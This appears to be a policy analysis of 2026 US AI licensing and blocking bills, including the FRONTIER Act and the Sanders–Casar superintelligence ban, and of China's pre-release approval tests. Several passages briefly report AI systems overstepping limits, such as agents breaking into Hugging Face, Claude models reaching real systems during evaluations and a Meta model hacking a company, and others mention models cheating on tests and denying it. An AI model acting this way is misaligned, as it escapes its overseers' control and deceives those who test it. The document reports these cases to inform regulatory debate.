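Cruz was also working on the bill that John Thune, the majority leader, was writing with Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, but aides and others described the main terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

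The burden of proof would be split between developers and officials. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But if that proof was weak, the developer could presumably still sell the model until officials judged it unsafe. Lawmakers would have to settle in the final text whether a demand for proof pauses a release. If a demand does pause a release, officials could delay a model by asking for more evidence, without having to defend a decision to block it.

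The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the bill dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, a much narrower set of concerns than the Hugging Face break-in raised.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered topics from cybersecurity to job training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

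The Act would require licenses only for auditors. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, this auditor would report on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risk well enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh it. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the auditor would then have 7 days to judge whether the plan was adequate. A bad report would not stop the company from releasing a model.

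Smaller developers would have fewer duties. Anyone releasing a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its risks, but could do so on the day of release. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and revenue above $50 million would also have to register before developing or operating such a model. To register, the developer would have to pay a fee and list its owners, addresses and contacts. The Act gives officials no power to refuse registration because of a model's risks.

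#### Emergency orders

The Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the release, internal use or further development of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

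Suppose that the Secretary issues an order and the developer contests it:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect, normally after the developer has had a chance to fix the problem |
| By 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| By 40 | The Secretary decides the case |
| By 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| By 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

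The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A developer could therefore lose about four and a half months before the first renewal, and much more if the danger continued.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision. The developer could go to court only after a final order, unless it raised a constitutional claim. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. To win, the developer would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favors the government.

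The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours. The Secretary could have blocked the agents' model only with evidence that something much worse was imminent.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act would also bar federal officials, including those in the White House, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Under the Act, Commerce could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, though it could have given another reason, such as use by a foreign military. Anthropic's main defense, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, might not have worked either, because the Act excludes information that is already public only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model".

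#### State law

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's preemption is narrower but has no expiration date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, which would affect the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomed the narrower scope.

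It also covers state rules that require outside approval for training or releasing a model, if the rules concern catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would therefore probably stop states from creating their own licenses for frontier AI, but it would not create a federal license.

| | Warner's bill | Senate leaders' draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval needed for release?** | No | No, but officials could block it | No, but officials could block it |
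| **Burden** | Nobody has to show safety or danger | Developer shows reasonable care; officials judge a model unsafe | Secretary shows imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Wait** | 21 days for every covered model | None reported unless blocked | None unless blocked, then up to 135 days before renewal |
| **State law** | Testing rules don't override it | Overridden | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

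### Why a power to block slows less than a license

A licensing requirement delays every model, while a power to block delays only the models that officials decide to stop. If companies finish 15 models a year and each needs a license that takes 3 months to review, the delays add up to 45 months. If the government can only block models, and it blocks one for the full 135 days, the total is under 5 months.

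The difference would be larger if the regulator were short of staff. Under licensing, every model would then have to wait for its review to start, whereas under a blocking power officials would investigate fewer models, and all 15 could go on sale.

A licensing official can delay a model by asking another question, and the developer then has to decide whether to sue. To block a model under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make written findings, disclose the evidence at a hearing and make new findings to keep the order in force. Because officials would have to defend these orders, they would probably reserve them for cases they expected to win.

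A power to block could still work like a license if developers were afraid to release anything without asking first. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request that had no stated legal basis. Violating an emergency order could cost a company $10 million a day, so it might seek informal clearance before a major launch. Published criteria and fixed deadlines would reduce this fear but probably not eliminate it.

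Emergency orders could also slow development in a way that a release gate could not, by stopping a company from using a model internally. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so the company couldn't use those outputs to train a successor. If a developer that normally finishes a model every 6 months had to stop all work for 135 days once in five years, its average pace would fall by about 7%, whereas waiting 3 months for approval before starting each new model would reduce its pace by a third.

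Even with the power to block a model, officials may learn about the danger too late, especially if the developer has already published the model's weights. Congress could deal with this by combining Warner's 21 days of access with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Officials would then have some time to examine a model before deciding whether to block it, and the developer could still release it if they did nothing.

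### Would a license violate the First Amendment?

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid people to publish something without an official's permission. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue that a license requirement is a prior restraint. That argument depends first on whether weights are speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

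The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, including by posting it online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too few procedural limits. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

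Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. The *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and the model produces text that people read.

A court might decide that weights are partly speech but mostly a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any ideas it expressed. Under that reasoning, a licensing rule based only on a model's ability to attack computers would have a fair chance of being upheld, but one that let officials reject a model for the political slant of its answers would probably be struck down. A rule against models that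 give weapons advice is harder to judge, because the danger comes from the information in the answers.

The objection is weaker for models that stay on the developer's computers. A company that sells access through an API isn't publishing the model's weights, so it would have to base its objection on the model's answers. Requiring approval before training regulates the use of computing power before there is a model to publish, which makes it look more like ordinary industrial regulation.

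#### Safeguards

Even a license for speech can be constitutional if it has strict procedural limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law requiring approval of films, but described an acceptable system. The censor must either approve the film or ask a court to forbid it within a short, fixed period. The censor has the burden of proof, and the court must decide promptly. Permit systems that don't consider content need fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required clear standards and access to judicial review for permits for large events in parks, but not the full *Freedman* procedure.

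If judges applied *Freedman* to model weights, they would remove most of what makes licensing slow. The regulator could not leave an application in a queue for nine months, and the government, not the developer, would have to prove its case in court. Licensing would then be close to a power to block models, with a short waiting period. Supporters who want licensing to delay AI would therefore have a stronger legal position if the law required approval before training.

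The FRONTIER Act has some of these safeguards, including deadlines, written findings and immediate access to court for constitutional claims. But the developer has to bring the case, and an order can last for months before a judge rules. Congress could strengthen the bill by requiring the Secretary to seek a court's approval within, say, two weeks of blocking the publication of weights. Warner's bill is easier to defend because it gives officials no discretion to refuse a model, although its 21-day ban on publishing still restricts speech if weights are speech. Its vague definition of a frontier model may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

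### After the November elections

The Senate leaders' talks stalled quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

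Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Like S. 2938, these bills will lapse then if they haven't passed. Cruz will also lose his committee chairmanship. In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She will have more influence over the next Senate bill than she had over this one, but any law will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

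Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. The poll is weak evidence of support for licensing, because a guardrail could be anything from a published risk report to the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that both parties seemed to support safety requirements, perhaps including independent testing and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act already contains both requirements.

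That bill, H.R. 9925, has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, as Targeted News Service reported. With so few weeks left in this Congress, she will probably have to introduce the bill again in January.

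## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a pause until a regulator exists

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23, 2026. The bill would stop advanced AI development immediately, and companies could not resume until a department that doesn't yet exist was ready to license them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let companies release models unless an official stepped in.

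In March, Sanders had introduced a blunter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a law on AI safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that law would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The pause in the September bill could end once the new department was working, without another vote in Congress.

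### What the bill would ban, pause and license

The bill permanently bans building or deploying artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate has a narrower definition, under which a system must show every characteristic on a list.

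The pause covers "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual threshold in other bills and about half of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department could later move the threshold as the technology advanced.

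After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill combines a company license with a release gate, and it adds a training gate if the department can reject a plan.

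The department would have complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. This would help it find models that a company had trained but not released, which most of the other bills would not regulate. It would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

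People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins adds that individual employees could face 10-year bans from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A rich developer might treat a fine of $10 million a day as a business expense, but its engineers would take the threat of prison seriously.

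### How long would the pause last?

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop advanced AI development while the government hired staff and wrote rules, whereas S. 5616 would have let developers release models while its review office wrote the rules. This makes the Sanders–Casar bill the clearest case of licensing as a way of slowing AI, since development would stop before anyone had applied for a license. The closest American precedent is probably the two-year halt in reactor licensing after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, though the reactor regulators already had an agency and a staff.

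Three earlier federal bodies give some idea of how long the start-up might take.

| New body | President signed the law | Milestone | Time since the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | Most of its agencies had joined by March 2003 | 3 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | Opened in July 2011 | 12 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | Issued its main mortgage lending rule in January 2013 | 30 months |
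| FDA's tobacco center | June 2009 | Made its first decisions on new products in June 2013 | 48 months |

The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly because it took over existing agencies, along with their staff and rules. An AI department would have little to take over. CAISSI, the government's AI testing center, has only about 30 employees.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, is a better comparison because it had to hire specialists and write new rules. Its main mortgage rule took two and a half years even though the law set a deadline. The bureau also could not use its new powers to supervise lenders outside the banking system until it had a director, and Senate Republicans refused to confirm one. In January 2012, President Obama appointed a director without the Senate's consent, and the Senate confirmed him 18 months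 later.

The tobacco center was part of the FDA, which had reviewed products for decades, but it still took four years to decide its first applications, allowing two new products and refusing four. Meanwhile, tobacco companies could keep selling most of their existing products.

Judging by this record, the AI department would probably need two to three years to open and finish writing its rules, and perhaps another year to approve its first model. Congress could shorten this by letting the department borrow staff and adopt CAISSI's tests, and agencies can skip the usual public comment period in an emergency. The shortest plausible time is perhaps a year, and there is no obvious upper limit.

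A 30-month pause would be a very large slowdown compared with the other proposals. A company that takes 80 days to build each version of its model would miss about 11 versions. The developer in the earlier example, which waits 3 months for approval after every 6 months of building, would take seven and a half years to lose 30 months.

#### Who could lengthen or shorten it

If courts read "fully staffed" literally, the requirement could prolong the pause, since federal agencies nearly always have vacancies. Even on a looser reading, senators who wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm a secretary, and Congress could provide too little money to hire reviewers.

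If a president who disliked the law tried to weaken the department in the usual way, by denying it money and staff, the pause would last longer. The president could help the industry more by filling the posts quickly and publishing brief, undemanding rules. Opponents could sue over such rules, and the pause might return if a judge struck them down.

The secretary might also end the pause for some companies by raising the threshold, if the secretary could do so before the rules were ready. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would let smaller developers proceed while keeping the largest training runs on hold.

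#### What could continue below the threshold

Companies could still do research on smaller models during the pause, and that research would gradually weaken it. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by two thirds each year. After 30 months, developers would need about one sixteenth as much. A run just under 10^25 operations would then produce a model as capable as one that needed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations when the pause began, an amount above the threshold in the Senate bills.

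This example probably overstates how much progress would continue during the pause, because some methods can be shown to work only in large training runs. But companies could also keep buying chips, so the first models after the pause might be a bigger jump than usual. The pause would then delay progress by less time than it lasted, and the new department's first cases would be unusually hard. The secretary could limit progress during the pause by lowering the threshold as methods improved, though the rules would then cover many more companies.

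### How much would be left to license?

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If Astra did qualify, it would have been superintelligent under the summary's definition, and the department would have had to supervise its destruction.

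By Stan's account, the text introduced later that month counts a system as superintelligent only if it beats people in most domains, so a model that only matched them could still get a license. But the difference between matching and beating people is small and hard to measure. The result would depend on whether the system was compared with an average adult or with the best expert in each field, and on which tasks the department chose to count. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to raise that objection. Companies unsure where the line was would probably stay well below it.

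Another part of the bill may leave even fewer systems to license. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Current models have already cheated on tests and denied it when testers asked. An AI agent that can write software may be able to change the programs that run it, even if it can't change its own weights. Taken literally, the ban could forbid most frontier models, however good their safeguards.

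The department might instead read the list as a set of faults to correct. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Stan calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign. On that reading, a developer could get a license after showing that it had removed the capability or reduced it enough, which would add a demanding test to the end of each project. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to train a model never to deceive anyone.

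Even under a strict reading, some advanced AI would remain legal. A company could apply to train a very large model for designing proteins or predicting the weather, since neither model would outperform people in most domains. Developers could also make general models cheaper or more reliable while keeping them under the limit. But the ban would permanently cap general ability, and today's leading developers are already near or above that cap. For them, the license would mostly govern how they used their existing capabilities.

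### The arguments over a pause

Sanders bases the case for a pause mainly on loss of control. His office cites the Hugging Face break-in and incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations during outside evaluations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

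The senator's office also quotes the companies' own promises, and Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold them to these. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic promised something similar in 2023 but has since dropped its commitment to pause alone. The bill goes further than these promises because it would stop every developer, not only those that decided their own safeguards were inadequate.

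Some AI company employees support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Scholz was not speaking for the company. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, also endorsed the bill. Their support suggests serious worry among people who build these systems, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

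The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). In response to such criticism, Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he too hopes for medical breakthroughs.

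Casar is right that much useful AI falls below the threshold, but a threshold of 10^25 operations would stop new versions of the general models that many researchers now use. The loss would grow with the length of the pause, which the sponsors have left open. In his statement, Castro doesn't address whether developers can control the systems that would bring these benefits. His argument is strongest against a pause that continues because the department can't hire people, since by then the delay would no longer add much safety.

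The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' fears. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill has little chance in this Congress. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins doubts that support from more moderate Democrats is assured.

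### Would the pause move AI development abroad?

A common objection is that an American pause would only change where companies build advanced AI. American developers might train their models in other countries, and Chinese developers would carry on.

Congress can apply criminal law to American citizens and companies abroad if it makes that intention clear. A developer would also find it hard to move its staff and an enormous data center beyond the government's reach, and export controls could keep it from taking the necessary chips.

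Chinese developers are harder to stop. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones on the market. By Anthropic's account, Kimi K2.7 could already find the vulnerabilities at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. If Chinese developers are 8 months behind and keep up their pace, they would reach the present American level 8 months into a 30-month pause and be ahead for the other 22.

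That calculation may understate how long the American lead would last. Leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is longer than the public comparison suggests. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, and a pause would give them fewer new models to copy. In November an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, although two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese progress would slow during an American pause. It seems unlikely to stop, though, and a pause of several years would probably outlast the lead.

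The sponsors' answer is to seek a worldwide ban. The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Sanders also urged President Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping during Xi's September visit to Washington. Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A president willing to sign the bill would presumably be more willing to negotiate, but could not make China agree.

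The timing is also awkward. The domestic pause would start immediately, but the new department would have to help the State Department pursue the agreements. For the first year or more, while the American lead was shrinking, the department might have hardly any staff to work out how to verify a treaty.

The United States can impose export controls without China's consent. Sanders's March bill would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws against the dangers of AI. This could slow Chinese developers and give their government a reason to pass similar laws, but it would have less effect on the chips China already has or makes itself.

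Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged the objection to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He responded that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address competition from China. Supporters have a better reply if they believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because building it first would then offer no protection. Someone who thinks the developer could control it would worry about which country built it first.

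## China's approval of AI services before release

Chinese developers, who could continue their work during an American pause, already need their government's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began approving generative AI services in August 2023 and had approved 1,245 by the end of October 2026. China is therefore the best place to see how requiring approval before release works in practice, although its officials test mainly for political content.

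### Which services need approval

China's approval system is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. According to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures apply to anyone who uses AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and research institutions that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

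The Measures have no compute threshold. A small company's chatbot needs approval, but the country's most capable model does not if only its developer uses it. Developers can also train any model without approval.

Public services need a security assessment and a filing only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The Measures don't define the phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers every public-facing AI service. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to products for business customers. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, advises judging them case by case.

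On paper, companies must file but do not need a license. The Measures refer to an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to 10 working days after launch. Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the system in opposite ways. Angela Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that regulators treated registration as a license, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

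The best evidence supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. It comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 about filings they had handled. Officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline if they dislike its answers. A company that launches anyway risks fines and a forced takedown, and some app stores won't list an AI app without a filing number.

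### From filing to approval

A company with its own public chatbot has to file twice. The first filing describes the company, the algorithm and the product, and is largely a formality. The second covers the model itself and is much harder. The first goes to the national CAC and the second to its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

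For the second filing, the company submits a safety assessment of its model, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also sets up accounts so that officials or their contractors can question the model. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run these tests or just forward the documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province. If the model's answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains it and tries again. No application formally fails, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

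A company whose app simply calls a model that someone else has already filed only needs to register with the local office. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and functions had been registered this way.

#### The question tests

The tests come from a national standard in force since November 2025, translated in State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
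|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The third test requires the model to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so that a developer can't pass the second test by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

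Developers write the question banks and can run the tests themselves. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version of the standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also let them hire an outside assessor and required the company's legal representative to sign the report. S. 5616 would have used a similar test run by the developer, but Chinese officials also question the model themselves.

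The question banks are often far larger than the minimum. A *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put them at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the refusal questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Published pass marks let companies prepare. According to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, some agencies now coach developers for the exam. This probably shortens reviews, but a model coached for an exam may do worse outside it. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Woo, 2025), quotes Sheehan as saying that Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak than American ones when the user writes in English.

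### How long approval takes

Baidu, China's main search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31, as The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) reported. The Measures were in force for only the last 16 days of that five-and-a-half-month wait. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for the government to finish its rules, though some may have gone into improving the product. Alibaba had also filed by then and was still waiting, according to Dawn (2023).

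Estimates of the usual wait now come mainly from companies that advise applicants. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives up to 40 working days, or about eight weeks, while Tech Jacks Solutions gives two to five months or more. Both estimates cover only the first, easier filing, so approval of a new chatbot probably takes longer unless the two reviews overlap.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate an average wait or a refusal rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process. But 60 of the 305 belonged to academic institutions, which may never have meant to release them.

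The number of approvals has risen every year:

| Period | New services approved | Average per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from August 15 | 64 | 14 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| 2026, to October 31 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2023 figure is the least certain because it is the total minus the 2024 approvals, and The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* gives only a little over 40 for the first six months.

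The CAC seems to have found ways to handle more applications. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of saving the full review for riskier models. That August the agency's director promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. Approvals then accelerated, but applications may have grown just as fast, so waits may not have gotten shorter.

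Even so, the CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, while the American testing center, CAISSI, has averaged about 24 evaluations a year. Chinese officials can go faster because developers do most of the testing and provincial offices share the work. Checking a chatbot's answers about politics is also much quicker than testing whether a model can break into a power grid. The faster reviews may also be less thorough. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify everything companies submit.

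#### Updates to approved models

The system would slow developers much more if every new version needed a new approval, but apparently most don't. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. Companies must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Only one approved service changed its filing in September and October 2026, though Chinese developers surely updated far more than one model in those months.

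DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had made only two algorithm filings by that November. The first appeared in the register seven months before that model's launch. For a developer like this, approval mostly delays the first product, so it is closer to a company license than to the model-by-model review in *Certified Safe*.

### Did approval hold back Chinese models?

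Mandatory approval has probably affected the release dates of Chinese chatbots and the topics they will discuss much more than the capabilities of the underlying models. Developers can keep training while they wait for approval. By late 2025, Chinese models were scoring well in international rankings, including for coding, despite more than two years of mandatory approval.

Much of the censorship also seems to come from filters that developers add around their models to satisfy the regulator. Woo reports that when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared. Some remained, so developers do change the models themselves too.

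Approval could still reduce capability, for example because a company waiting for it gets no feedback on its service from the Chinese public. Baidu's chairman, Robin Li, said that opening Ernie Bot would bring feedback from a huge number of users, which the company would use to improve its model (TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023)). The loss of feedback was probably largest in 2023, when few services were open and the companies approved first had a head start.

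The rules on training data could matter more in the long run. A developer may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category broad enough to include harm to China's national image. A strict reading could exclude a lot of good foreign writing. In practice, developers train on foreign sites such as Wikipedia and sometimes use keywords and blacklists to remove the forbidden parts. It is unclear how much capability their models lose as a result.

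Bit Wise suggests that some companies may also avoid the wait by concentrating on business customers or launching abroad first. This would delay Chinese consumers' access to the technology without delaying its development.

#### Approval and the chip shortage

Chinese developers have also had trouble getting advanced chips, because the United States has restricted exports of them since October 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the chip restrictions from that of the approval system, because the two began within a year of each other and ChatGPT appeared in between.

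A shortage of chips limits how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve, whereas an approval requirement can keep finished models from being released. If approval were the main reason that Chinese models trail American ones by some months, Chinese companies would have equally good models ready and could sell them abroad, where the Measures don't apply. But the models they offer abroad are behind as well. This suggests that the gap arises earlier in development, from constraints such as chips, money or research, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to chips.

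China's experience is therefore weak evidence that licensing in general doesn't slow progress. It shows that developers can advance quickly when they need approval before release but the tests are modest, repeat reviews are few and internal work is exempt. A requirement for approval before training, or a test that many models couldn't pass, might have had a very different effect.

### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

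The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions in the main test bank. The other 14, which include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information, need only 20 each. None of the 31 is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or about an AI system escaping its operators' control. Heron, the hypothetical model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, could probably pass.

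The 2024 version told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

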